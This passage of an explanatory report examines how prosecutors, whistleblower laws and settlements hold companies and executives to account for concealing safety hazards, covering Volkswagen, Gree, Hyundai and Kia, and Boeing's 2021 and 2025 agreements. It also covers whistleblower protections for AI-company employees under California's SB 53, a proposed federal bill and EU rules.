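US prosecutors charged several more people, including Martin Winterkorn, Volkswagen's former chief executive. Most stayed in Germany, which does not normally extradite its citizens outside the European Union. Winterkorn, who denies wrongdoing, went on trial in Braunschweig in September 2024, but the court halted the case within weeks because of his health. Proceedings against 31 other defendants were still open in Braunschweig at the time of the 2025 verdicts, which are not yet final.

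Stadler's conviction is the closest any of these cases came to punishing a chief executive for silence. He admitted letting Audi keep selling diesels after he had reason to suspect they were rigged. Under German law, a person with a duty to act can commit fraud by omission.

#### General Motors and Takata

Prosecutors did not charge anyone at General Motors over the ignition switch, although the company dismissed 15 employees. Knowledge of the defect was spread among engineers, lawyers and committees, and late reporting was not itself a crime.

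In January 2017 the Justice Department announced wire fraud and conspiracy charges against three Takata executives, accusing them of falsifying inflator test reports. They were in Japan, and no US jury has heard the case.

#### Gree's burning dehumidifiers

Simon Chu and Charley Loh are the clearest example of executives going to prison for not telling a regulator about a hazard. They were senior officers and part owners of Gree USA, which sold dehumidifiers made by its Chinese partner. In September 2012 they received several reports that the dehumidifiers were defective and could catch fire. They kept selling the machines for at least six months before informing the Consumer Product Safety Commission, according to CBS News' *LA County executives sentenced for faulty dehumidifiers*, which links the machines to more than 450 fires.

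Prosecutors indicted the two men in March 2019. In November 2023 a Los Angeles jury convicted them of conspiring to defraud the commission and of failing to report the defect, but acquitted them of wire fraud, as MyNewsLA reported. In June 2025 the judge sentenced Chu to 38 months and Loh to 40. According to Retail & Consumer Products Law's *Corporate Executives Are Sentenced in First-Ever Criminal Prosecution for Failure to Report* (2025), these were the first prison sentences for failing to report under the Consumer Product Safety Act, which was by then more than 50 years old.

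The split verdict fits the limits of wire fraud, since the jury convicted on only the two charges that concerned the regulator. Prosecutors also had a charge they lacked against GM's staff, because the consumer-product law makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully fail to report, including for officers who authorize the failure.

Executives at Magellan Diagnostics fared better after hiding from the FDA a malfunction that made the company's lead tests read too low, possibly for tens of thousands of children and other patients. In March 2025 the former chief executive and chief operating officer pleaded guilty to felonies that included failing to notify the agency of changes and corrections to the devices. They received 12 and nine months of home detention, respectively. The quality director pleaded guilty to making false statements and received a year's probation. Johnson, in *United States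 v. Winslow*, presents the case as a sign that prosecutors still rely on *Park*. But the executives admitted intending to defraud or mislead, so prosecutors did not need the doctrine to convict them.

### Rank and blame

Research cited in *Jobs and Punishment* found that when public companies receive deferred prosecution agreements, prosecutors charge individuals in only about a third of cases, and mostly people in middle or low positions. During the Obama administration, the Justice Department told prosecutors to focus more on individuals, yet only five of the 21 agreements signed in 2018 came with individual prosecutions.

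The cases above are too few to prove a trend, but they suggest why blame falls on employees below senior management. Most fraud charges depend on what a person knew, and the people who handle a problem every day leave the most evidence. Forkner, for example, put his thoughts in messages to a colleague. A regulatory specialist at the device maker Aesculap forged FDA clearance letters and went to prison for a year, while the company later received a non-prosecution agreement. Senior managers see summaries, which may leave out the bad news. At Gree USA, by contrast, the people who received the fire reports also owned part of the business and decided what to tell the commission.

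Some senior people may be less guilty. The most senior of the four men convicted in Braunschweig received the lightest sentence, and prosecutors have no duty to charge a chief executive who did not know. But executives can influence what they know, as Muilenburg did by not looking into Forkner's message. Under a rule like *Park*'s, prosecutors would ask whether he had the power to correct what Boeing had told the FAA, and his failure to look into the message would not be a defense.

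Prosecuting a mid-level employee can also fail. Forkner's lawyers could point to the more powerful people who were not on trial, and former FAA engineer Richard Reed, who thought Forkner "certainly not innocent", still called him a scapegoat.

### Executives of AI companies

AI executives who knowingly lie to a federal agency face the same criminal laws as anyone else. AI safety laws add little personal liability. California's frontier AI law puts its duties and civil penalties on the developer and does not require a chief executive to certify that the company's safety documents are accurate. The European Union's AI Act likewise imposes its fines for general-purpose models on the company.

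States can also try to hold executives liable under consumer law. On June 1, 2026, Florida sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, accused the company of suppressing internal safety warnings, according to WLRN's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026). The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) seeks to hold Altman personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct".

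Altman does not face prison in Florida's suit because it is civil, and the state has yet to prove its claims. The suit concerns OpenAI's statements to the public rather than to a regulator. Florida alleges that Altman personally directed ChatGPT's safety policies and chose which features to release. It therefore seeks to hold him liable for his own actions, as is usual for officers, rather than for his position alone, as in *Park*. If this argument succeeds, the heads of other AI companies would have a reason to avoid safety decisions, unless courts also hold them responsible for neglecting those decisions.

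Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. The officers and directors who sign such a filing can be personally liable to investors for material misstatements in it, even if they did not intend to deceive, unless they show that they investigated with reasonable care. Once the company is public, its chief executive and chief financial officer would also have to sign the Sarbanes-Oxley certifications every quarter.

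Those certifications could help bring a dangerous-capability finding to the chief executive's attention if it were serious enough to delay a product or invite a lawsuit. Anthropic would then have to consider whether its investors needed to know. The certifications would not cover a finding that threatened the public but not the share price, and they would not require the executives to tell a safety agency.

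## Do whistleblower laws bring hidden hazards to light?

Prosecutors can't charge anyone over a hazard that nobody outside the company knows about, and its employees are the people most likely to know. To encourage them to report problems, many US laws bar employers from punishing staff who do, and a few offer rewards for information that leads to a penalty.

The clearest success in product safety is the Hyundai and Kia case, in which an engineer's documents led to $210 million in penalties and earned him more than $24 million. But no insider is known to have told regulators about Boeing's deception over MCAS before the crashes, or about Volkswagen's software before the road tests.

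### Protection from retaliation

Whistleblower protection laws offer a remedy after an employer has retaliated. An aviation worker who is fired for reporting a safety problem has 90 days to complain to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the Labor Department agency that handles such complaints for many industries. The worker need only show that the report contributed to the firing. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired the worker anyway. A worker who wins can get the job back, with lost pay and compensation.

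The aviation whistleblower law, passed in 2000, originally named only airlines and their contractors, so a manufacturer's employee had to argue that the company counted as an airline's contractor. The 2020 Act that followed the MAX crashes extended the law to manufacturers and their suppliers.

Retaliation cases can take years. John Barnett, a quality manager on Boeing's 787, complained to OSHA in January 2017 that Boeing had retaliated against him for reporting defects. The FAA upheld some of his concerns about missing parts that year. He died in March 2024, before he had finished giving evidence in the case.

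The Sarbanes-Oxley Act gives employees of companies listed on US stock markets similar protection, with the same burden of proof. They have 180 days to complain to the Labor Department and can go to federal court if it has not decided within another 180 days. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that they do not have to prove the employer meant to retaliate. But the Act covers only reports of fraud and breaches of SEC rules, so an engineer who warns that a sensor could bring down an aircraft has to connect that danger to something the company told its investors.

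### Payment for information

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress told the SEC to pay for tips. Someone who volunteers original information that leads to more than $1 million in penalties receives between 10% and 30% of what the government collects. The money comes from the companies and people who broke the law, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The share is larger if the information was important or the whistleblower also reported the problem inside the company, and smaller if they waited too long or took part in the misconduct.

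The SEC awarded more than $60 million to 48 people in fiscal year 2025. The next year it made 65 awards worth more than $158 million, according to *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026), written for a law firm that represents whistleblowers.

The SEC's whistleblower program can expose safety hazards indirectly. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle the SEC's claims that it had misled investors about the MAX. An insider whose tip had led to that case could have received between $20 million and $60 million. But the SEC had no authority to order changes to the aircraft.

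Congress created a similar program for vehicle safety in 2015. It is open to current and former employees and contractors of carmakers, parts suppliers and dealerships, and has the same percentages and $1 million threshold, according to Covington's *NHTSA Publishes Whistleblower Program Final Rule* (2024). Outsiders such as the West Virginia researchers who tested Volkswagen's diesels would not qualify.

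NHTSA was slow to set up its whistleblower program. Congress gave it 18 months to write the rules, but it did not propose them until April 2023 or finish them until December 2024, according to Morgan Lewis' *NHTSA Promulgates Final Rule on Whistleblower Program* (2025). It then delayed enforcing them until March 2025 while new officials reviewed them, according to Foley & Lardner's *NHTSA Adopts Final Rule to Formalize its Whistleblower Program* (2025). The rules explain how to submit information and how the agency decides on awards.

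NHTSA could make awards even without the rules, but by March 2026 it had made only one, according to its *Whistleblower Program* page. The SEC makes dozens a year. NHTSA makes fewer partly because it imposes few penalties above $1 million, and awards can come only from those penalties.

### The Hyundai and Kia engines

Kim Gwang-ho had worked at Hyundai in South Korea for more than 20 years when he moved to the team that decides on recalls. In 2015 Hyundai recalled about half a million Sonata sedans in the United States, blaming a manufacturing flaw that could make the engine stall. Kim believed, based on an internal report, that the engine's design was also at fault. If so, Hyundai would have to repair many more models, at much greater cost.

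He raised his concerns inside the company without success. In August 2016 he flew to Washington and gave NHTSA 250 pages of internal documents about the engine and nine other alleged faults, according to the Taipei Times (2017). Hyundai denied his allegations and fired him that November, accusing him of leaking trade secrets to the media. A South Korean government body ordered Hyundai to reinstate him under the country's whistleblower law, and the company disputed the order.

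NHTSA opened investigations into Hyundai and Kia in May 2017. Broken engine parts could cut a car's power and, in the worst cases, puncture the engine block, causing an oil leak and a fire. The agency concluded that both carmakers had known of the defect before they recalled the cars and had reported it too late. It also found that they had given it inaccurate information.

In November 2020 the companies accepted penalties totaling $210 million over recalls of more than 1.6 million vehicles. They paid the government less than that total, as Ford did in its later settlement.

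| Part of the penalty | Hyundai | Kia |
|---|---|---|
| Paid to the government | $54 million | $27 million |
| To spend on safety data and testing | $40 million | $16 million |
| Deferred, and due only if the company broke the agreement | $46 million | $27 million |

Kim's lawyers argued that his award should also be based on the money the companies had promised to spend, which would have raised it to $41.1 million. NHTSA refused, because the law allows it to share only what the government has collected. In November 2021 it awarded him the maximum 30% of the $81 million paid, or $24.3 million. NHTSA's *Order Determining Whistleblower Award*, which conceals his identity, calls his material the "cornerstone" of its case against the two companies.

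Hyundai had already recalled some of the engines, so the risk of failure was known before Kim came forward. He showed what the company knew and when, and explained how its Korean headquarters made recall decisions for both Hyundai and Kia. At General Motors, that kind of evidence emerged only after the company itself had reported the faulty ignition switch. South Korean authorities also acted on Kim's information. The transport ministry ordered Hyundai and Kia to recall about 240,000 vehicles, and prosecutors later indicted three former Hyundai executives on charges of hiding the engine problem, according to Asia Business Daily's *Prosecutors Raid Hyundai Motor Office...Investigating Leak of Investigation Secrets Allegation*.

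It is unclear how much the prospect of money influenced him. NHTSA had never paid an award when he flew to Washington, and he waited five years for his. In 2017 he told a reporter that he expected to be the last whistleblower in South Korea's car industry, because there were "just too many things to lose".

### Insiders at Boeing and Volkswagen

Some Boeing employees raised concerns, but mostly within the company or after the crashes. In June 2018, four months before the first crash, Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory, asked the head of the program to pause production because exhausted workers were making mistakes. Boeing kept the line running. Pierson later wrote to the chief executive, the board and federal agencies, and testified to Congress in December 2019, but his warnings were about factory quality, not MCAS.

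Curtis Ewbank, an engineer who had worked on the MAX, filed an internal ethics complaint after the second crash. He alleged that managers had rejected, partly because of cost, a backup system that might have detected the false sensor readings. By then the FAA had grounded the aircraft and Congress was investigating, so officials were ready to listen. Whistleblowers also supplied much of the evidence for the Senate Commerce Committee staff's report on Boeing's influence over the FAA's simulator tests.

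At Volkswagen, the engineers who objected to the cheating software in 2006 took their concerns to supervisors, who overruled them. None is known to have gone to the EPA. An employee finally told California officials the truth 17 months after Volkswagen learned of the road tests, and the officials took him seriously partly because they already distrusted the company. The following year, a former technology employee at Volkswagen's US subsidiary sued, alleging that the company had fired him for objecting to the deletion of data, but the case ended without a trial.

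A Volkswagen engineer would have had little financial reason to speak up. The vehicle-safety whistleblower program did not yet exist, and it doesn't cover emissions. The Clean Air Act lets the EPA pay up to $10,000 for information about violations.

### Do rewards produce better tips?

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007) traced who exposed reported fraud cases at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 19% of them, more than industry regulators (16%), the media (14%), auditors (14%) or the SEC (6%).

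Dyck and colleagues also compared health care with other industries. The False Claims Act lets a private person sue a company that has cheated the government and keep a share of the money recovered. It matters most in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. In the final version of the study, employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care but only 14% in industries where such lawsuits were not generally available. The difference suggests that a financial reward may encourage employees to come forward, but health care differs from other industries in many other ways. The sample also includes only frauds that somebody discovered, so it can't show what share of all frauds employees reveal.

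Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, had a stronger way to isolate the effect of money. They used federal appeals court rulings that made False Claims Act suits more or less lucrative for whistleblowers in the court's region. Individual whistleblowers do not control the timing of these rulings. The data covered about 1,600 employees who filed suits between 1994 and 2012, according to *Whistleblower Reward Programs Work, Harvard Business School Study Says* by Constantine Cannon, the law firm that represented Kim. Where rewards rose, employees filed more suits, and the government investigated them for longer and joined a larger share.

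If bigger rewards had mainly attracted baseless claims, the government should have joined a smaller share. So this is good evidence that bigger rewards improved the quality of tips as well as their number, at least for fraud against the government. Rewards may also discourage misconduct. Heemin Lee's research, as described by the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, found that state versions of the False Claims Act and the SEC's program can help deter fraud.

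#### False tips and bypassed managers

Critics say rewards flood agencies with worthless tips. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal year 2025, but roughly 12,000 came from two people. The agency denied awards to 275 claimants that year and barred five from the program for frivolous claims. Reviewing worthless tips takes staff time, but a few people who file repeatedly are easier to manage than thousands who send plausible but mistaken tips.

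Another objection is that employees who hope for a reward will go straight to the government and give the company no chance to fix the problem. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos, 2019), an earlier paper by the same researchers, found that only half of the whistleblowers who sued had reported internally first, and that only 30% of the cases ended in a settlement. But employees were less likely to report internally at poorly governed companies, which were also less likely to investigate and more likely to retaliate. Many of those who didn't report internally may have been right to think it wouldn't work.

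Employees might also delay reporting so that the harm, and therefore the penalty, grows. The SEC reduced eight awards for unreasonable delay in 2025, which suggests that this happens occasionally. Delay matters more for a dangerous product than for an accounting fraud, because people can die in the meantime.

These studies all concern financial fraud, where employees can usually tell that something illegal is happening and the government can recover money. An engineer with a worrying test result may not know whether it counts as a defect, and there may be no penalty for years, if ever. Kim's case shows that rewards can work for safety hazards, but one award in more than a decade is too little to show how often they do.

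### The OpenAI exit agreements

In 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize it. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk. After press reports in May, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested equity and released former employees from the agreements.

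In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them because those laws protect reports of illegal conduct, and many of the risks they feared came from conduct that was not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop using agreements to silence concerns about risk, and to let employees warn their boards, regulators and, if necessary, the public.

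The next month, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had also discouraged staff from going to federal authorities. An SEC rule prohibits anyone from impeding a person from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency. In fiscal year 2024, the SEC brought 11 cases against companies and people that had obstructed whistleblowers, partly through restrictive agreements, and one ended in a record $18 million penalty. But the rule doesn't protect someone who warns the public about a model, because it covers only reports to the SEC about securities law.

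In January 2026 the AI company OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had recently objected to a planned product and raised concerns about child safety. The company says it dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Under a whistleblower law like the one for aviation, OpenAI would have had to prove that it would have fired her even if she had not raised her concerns. Sayidali and colleagues argue that it is almost impossible for anyone in her position to prove retaliation.

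### New protections for AI workers

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has since January 2026 protected whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which developers must report to the state. These employees may report breaches of the law, or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

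Employees can take these concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The law does not protect employees who warn the press, which was how Kokotajlo's dispute became public. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group of people the law protects and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Earlier versions also covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. Dropping them matters because developers hire outside experts to test their models. California's general whistleblower law still protects employees outside the safety teams, but only when they report suspected illegality. A software engineer who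 comes across a dangerous but lawful test result is therefore less protected than a safety researcher with the same information.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further. It would protect employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the danger is neither catastrophic nor illegal. Federal law has used that standard for government employees for decades. The bill would also stop companies from forcing retaliation disputes into private arbitration through agreements signed in advance. Twenty-two groups backed the bill in a letter, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

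By June 2026 the bill had not moved since it was sent to committee on the day Grassley introduced it, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. That month Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft in the House, also contains a section against retaliation. In September senators from both parties were negotiating a separate AI safety bill, prompted largely by an Anthropic researcher's resignation, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

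In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office opened an online tool through which people with a professional connection to an AI developer can report suspected breaches of the AI Act, anonymously if they wish. Since August 2026 the EU's general whistleblower rules have protected people who report such breaches. The rules cover contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees, and in some circumstances they protect people who go public, but they offer little practical help to someone fired in San Francisco.

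| | Who has protection | What they can report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Breaches of the law, or specific and substantial dangers from a catastrophic risk |
| Proposed federal Act | Employees, plus contractors in the defense-bill version | Violations of federal law, or substantial and specific dangers |
| EU rules | Anyone who learned of the breach through work | Breaches of the AI Act |

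Neither California nor the EU pays for information about AI, and copying the SEC's program would not help much in California. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, while the SEC pays only when penalties exceed $1 million. A whistleblower who reported a danger that broke no rule would get no reward, because there would be no penalty.

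## Do settlements and deferred prosecutions make companies more candid?

There is little evidence that settlements and deferred prosecutions make companies more candid. Boeing signed a deferred prosecution agreement in January 2021, and three years later prosecutors concluded that it had breached the agreement. A judge then rejected a proposed guilty plea, and in November 2025 the criminal case ended without a conviction. Volkswagen and General Motors both had to accept independent monitors and completed their settlements, but it is hard to tell how much the settlements changed how they dealt with regulators.

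### The $2.5 billion agreement

About a tenth of the money in Boeing's 2021 agreement was a criminal fine.

| Payment | Amount | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for airlines | $1.77 billion | 70% |
| Fund for relatives of the crash victims | $500 million | 20% |
| Criminal fine | $243.6 million | 10% |

Boeing had already set aside the money for the airlines in its accounts, according to Levin (2021), *Boeing to pay $2.5 billion to settle 737 Max fraud charge*. The fine was less than one day of Boeing's 2018 revenue. City A.M.'s *Boeing to pay $2.5 billion to settle U.S. criminal probe* reported that prosecutors described the fine as at the "low end" of the sentencing guidelines.

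According to PubK Group, prosecutors did not require a monitor for Boeing, although its cooperation had been significantly delayed and prosecutors knew about its earlier safety and quality problems. Michael Stumo, whose daughter died in the Ethiopian Airlines crash, told NPR (2021) that the deal was "a Boeing protection agreement".

### How Boeing broke the agreement

On January 5, 2024, two days before the agreement's three-year term ended, a door plug (a panel that fills an unused exit) came off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Prosecutors still had six months to decide whether Boeing had complied. On May 14 they told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to run a compliance program that could prevent and detect fraud throughout its operations.

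The U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) sets out the grounds. Before delivering a MAX to a US customer, Boeing had to certify to the FAA that the aircraft matched its approved design and was safe to fly. The employee who signed relied on factory records, and prosecutors concluded that Boeing had done too little to make sure those records were accurate.

Boeing recognized in its risk assessments from 2021 to 2023 that doing assembly steps out of order could lead it to deliver an unsafe aircraft, but senior executives prioritized moving aircraft through the factory over fixing this. Workers also sometimes removed parts without creating the required record, so nobody was prompted to check that the parts had been put back properly. Accident investigators found that this had happened with the Alaska Airlines door plug, which left the factory without its four bolts.

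Employees also had to stamp records to confirm that they had completed each job. Boeing received hundreds of internal reports of improper stamping. In April 2024 it told prosecutors that workers at its 787 plant in South Carolina had stamped work as complete when it was not.

Prosecutors did not accuse Boeing of a new conspiracy to deceive the FAA, and they credited it with improvements, including a policy on formal communications with regulators and mandatory training on being open with them. Those reforms addressed the type of deception Boeing had admitted in 2021. Boeing's compliance staff had much less influence in the factories, where false records could still lead the company to give the FAA a false certificate.

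The department itself judged that Boeing had breached the 2021 agreement, which left that decision entirely to prosecutors. Boeing nevertheless hinted in court that it could contest the finding.

### The guilty plea that a judge rejected

In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy to defraud the United States. The deal would have required it to pay another $243.6 million fine, spend at least $455 million on compliance and safety, and accept an independent monitor, according to JURIST's *Boeing will plead guilty to fraud conspiracy in US criminal case* (2024).

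On December 5, 2024, Judge Reed O'Connor of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas rejected the deal in *United States of America v. The Boeing Company* (2024). He objected to how the department would have chosen and used the monitor. Under the deal, the department had to choose one in keeping with its "commitment to diversity and inclusion". O'Connor concluded that this would require it to consider race, although the department insisted that it would choose on merit alone.

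O'Connor also objected that the deal sidelined the court. The monitor would have reported to the department, and Boeing could have vetoed one of six candidates. O'Connor could not have required Boeing to follow the monitor's anti-fraud recommendations as a condition of probation. He reasoned that the court needed a role because prosecutors had already overseen Boeing for three years and failed to make it comply.

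In Bloomberg Law's *Judge Didn't Need to Cite DEI to Reject Boeing Deal, Experts Say*, Todd Haugh, a professor of business law and ethics, called the diversity issue "a bit of a red herring" and said Judge O'Connor should have focused on oversight. O'Connor's objection about oversight was stronger than his objection about diversity. But rejecting the deal led to weaker oversight, because the next deal had no monitor.

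### The 2025 non-prosecution agreement

After President Trump took office, the Justice Department dropped its demand for a guilty plea. On May 29, 2025, it signed a non-prosecution agreement (NPA) with Boeing and asked O'Connor to dismiss the charge.

| | 2021 DPA | 2024 plea deal | 2025 NPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | No | Yes | No |
| New criminal fine | $243.6 million | $243.6 million | $243.6 million |
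| For victims' families | $500 million | Left to the judge | $444.5 million |
| Required spending on compliance and safety | No set amount | At least $455 million | At least $455 million |
| Outside check | None | Independent monitor | Consultant chosen by Boeing |
| Outcome | Boeing broke it | Judge rejected it | In force |

The NPA's three sums total about $1.1 billion. The appeals court later called this "$1.1 billion in fines", but only $243.6 million of it was a fine. Together with Boeing's earlier fine, that came to $487.2 million, the legal maximum for the charge. Boeing could count compliance spending from as early as July 2024 toward the $455 million. The families' fund would provide about $1.3 million for each person killed, on top of about $1.4 million each from the 2021 fund.

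The NPA also requires Boeing, for at least two years, to promptly tell prosecutors about any evidence or allegation that its employees defrauded the FAA, another regulator or an airline customer. When the term ends, Boeing's chief executive and chief financial officer must certify that the company has done so, and knowingly lying in that certificate could be a crime under Section 1001. This gives Boeing's top managers a personal reason to ask whether staff have deceived a regulator. But the reporting requirement covers fraud, not hazards, so an engineer's honest but mistaken belief that a dangerous system is safe would not trigger it.

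#### The judge's criticism

On November 6, 2025, Judge O'Connor granted the dismissal, although he disagreed with most of the reasons for it. He wrote in *United States of America v. The Boeing Company* (N.D. Tex. 2025) that the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public".

Prosecutors had argued that a trial was risky because a jury had acquitted Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot. O'Connor called their claim of risk "unserious", because Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer had signed a confession covering every element of the crime. He also noted that the department had insisted in 2024 that Boeing could not fix its culture without an independent monitor, but a year later trusted Boeing to pick its own consultant.

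The department pointed to Boeing's "meaningful progress" and the FAA's closer oversight. Some of that progress is documented, but Insurance Journal reported that in September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for safety violations. These included interference with safety officials' independence and violations connected to the door plug accident. Boeing has since regained its power to issue airworthiness certificates, so the accuracy of its factory records matters even more.

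### Why judges can rarely refuse a deal

A judge's power depends on the kind of deal. Under the federal rules for guilty pleas, a judge can reject an agreed sentence as too lenient or against the public interest, as O'Connor did in 2024.

A DPA needs a judge's approval only because the law sets a deadline for criminal trials, and the judge has to agree to pause it. In 2015 a judge in Washington refused to do so for Fokker Services, a Dutch aviation company accused of breaking US sanctions, because he thought its deal was too lenient. The appeals court overturned his decision in *United States v. Fokker Services* (2016), holding that a judge may check that the delay is really meant to let the company prove its good conduct, but may not second-guess the decision to defer prosecution. The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Texas, ruled in Boeing's case in 2023 that judges cannot review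 the substance of a DPA.

No judge has to approve a non-prosecution agreement if prosecutors sign it without filing charges. Boeing's agreement went before Judge O'Connor only because the 2021 charge was still pending, and Rule 48(a) requires "leave of court" to dismiss a charge. He had to presume that prosecutors were acting in good faith, and could refuse only with evidence that they had betrayed the public interest, for example by taking a bribe or dropping the case out of dislike for a victim.

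The judge might also have achieved little by refusing to dismiss the charge, because Boeing and the department had agreed that prosecutors would still be bound by their promise not to pursue it. The families called this an "unprecedented effort to short-circuit" his review and asked him to appoint a special prosecutor, but he declined.

The main argument for these limits is that the Constitution assigns prosecution to the executive branch, and a judge who could force a prosecution would be acting as both prosecutor and judge. But the limits had a perverse result in Boeing's case, where O'Connor could block the deal that included a conviction and a monitor but not the one that had neither. Judges have more say in England, where a DPA takes effect only if a judge finds that it is in the interests of justice and that its terms are fair, reasonable and proportionate.

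### What the victims' families could do

The Crime Victims' Rights Act gives victims of federal crimes the right to confer with prosecutors, to be told of a plea bargain or deferred prosecution agreement in a timely manner, and to be treated fairly. They can assert those rights in court, but they cannot make prosecutors bring a case.

In February 2020, during its criminal investigation of Boeing, the Justice Department told a representative of the Ethiopian Airlines victims that there was no such investigation. It later apologized for a "miscommunication". The department settled the case in January 2021 without consulting the families, because it wrongly believed that the law did not count them as crime victims. O'Connor found that this had violated their rights but that he could not change the DPA. In December 2023 the Fifth Circuit called their request for a remedy premature.

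By the time the families returned to the Fifth Circuit, Boeing had broken the DPA. On March 31, 2026, the court ruled in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* that the agreement no longer bound anyone, so there was nothing left to challenge. It found that prosecutors had properly conferred with the families in 2025, on a video call about two weeks before signing the NPA. It also held that it had no jurisdiction to review whether dropping the charge was in the public interest.

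The families were told first that their challenge was "premature" and then that it was too late. Their lawyer called this "a cruel judicial bait-and-switch" in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights*. The complaint is persuasive about the 2021 violation, which the courts acknowledged but never remedied. It is weaker about 2025, since a lawyer for more than 60 families told O'Connor that prosecutors had consulted them reasonably. The families were also divided, and the department counted relatives of 110 victims who supported settling before trial or did not oppose the NPA, according to Fortune (2025).

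The Fifth Circuit refused to rehear the case in May 2026 (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*), and its ruling formally took effect on June 18.

Victims can have even less power when prosecutors never file a charge. In a case brought by a victim of Jeffrey Epstein, another federal appeals court held that victims cannot sue to enforce their right to confer with prosecutors if there is no criminal case, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Was it Lawful for the Justice Department to Reach a Secret Non-Prosecution*. People harmed by a hazard that a company hid from its regulator might therefore learn of a non-prosecution agreement only after it was final.

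### Monitors at General Motors and Volkswagen

General Motors and Volkswagen both had monitors, although only Volkswagen was convicted. Bart Schwartz, a former federal prosecutor, oversaw GM's handling of safety defects and recalls. The court dismissed the charge against GM when its three-year deferred prosecution agreement ended in September 2018. Larry Thompson, a former deputy attorney general, monitored Volkswagen until September 2020, when he certified that its compliance program was adequate.

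GM became quicker to report defects, but the change came before its deferred prosecution agreement. In 2014, after the ignition-switch scandal broke, it issued 84 recalls covering more than 30 million vehicles. Prosecutors did not settle with it until September 2015. Publicity, lawsuits and NHTSA's demands probably mattered more than the agreement, though the monitor it required may have helped the change last.

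GM's subsidiary Cruise filed a misleading crash report in 2023, five years after the monitor's work at GM ended. This is mixed evidence on whether GM became more candid, because GM urged Cruise to correct the report.

Outsiders can learn little from monitors' work because the reports usually stay secret. When a customer of the bank HSBC asked to see a monitor's report, a federal appeals court ruled in 2017 that the public had no right to it because it was not a court document. Monitors are also expensive and depend on the company for information. Still, a monitor chosen by prosecutors has less reason to please the company than a consultant the company hires.

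### Do the penalties deter deception?

A fine deters a calculating company only if the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it exceeds the expected gain. Boeing's first fine equaled its estimated gain of $243.6 million, so on those numbers the deception would have been profitable on average unless punishment was certain. Boeing has now paid twice that amount, which lowers the break-even chance of punishment to 50%.

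But fines were a small part of what the scandal cost Boeing. The company put the cost of the MAX's grounding at around $20 billion, which is large enough to deter even if the chance of paying it is only a little over 1%. That cost came from the crashes, though, not the lie itself, so a manager who is sure the product is safe will not expect to pay it.

Investors also punish some kinds of deception much more than others. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), Karpoff, Lee and Martin studied 585 companies that the SEC had pursued for misstating their finances between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company, but the estimated loss from damaged reputations was more than 7.5 times as large. In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005), Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly found no such extra loss for companies that broke environmental rules, whose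 market value fell by about as much as they paid in legal penalties.

This is probably because false accounts hurt investors, who then distrust the company, while pollution mostly hurts other people. Concealed safety hazards fall somewhere in between. Volkswagen lost about a third of its market value in two trading days after the EPA exposed its cheating, but it had deceived its customers as well as the regulator. If a company has misled only a regulator and bystanders, investors may do little to punish it, and the size of the legal penalty matters more.

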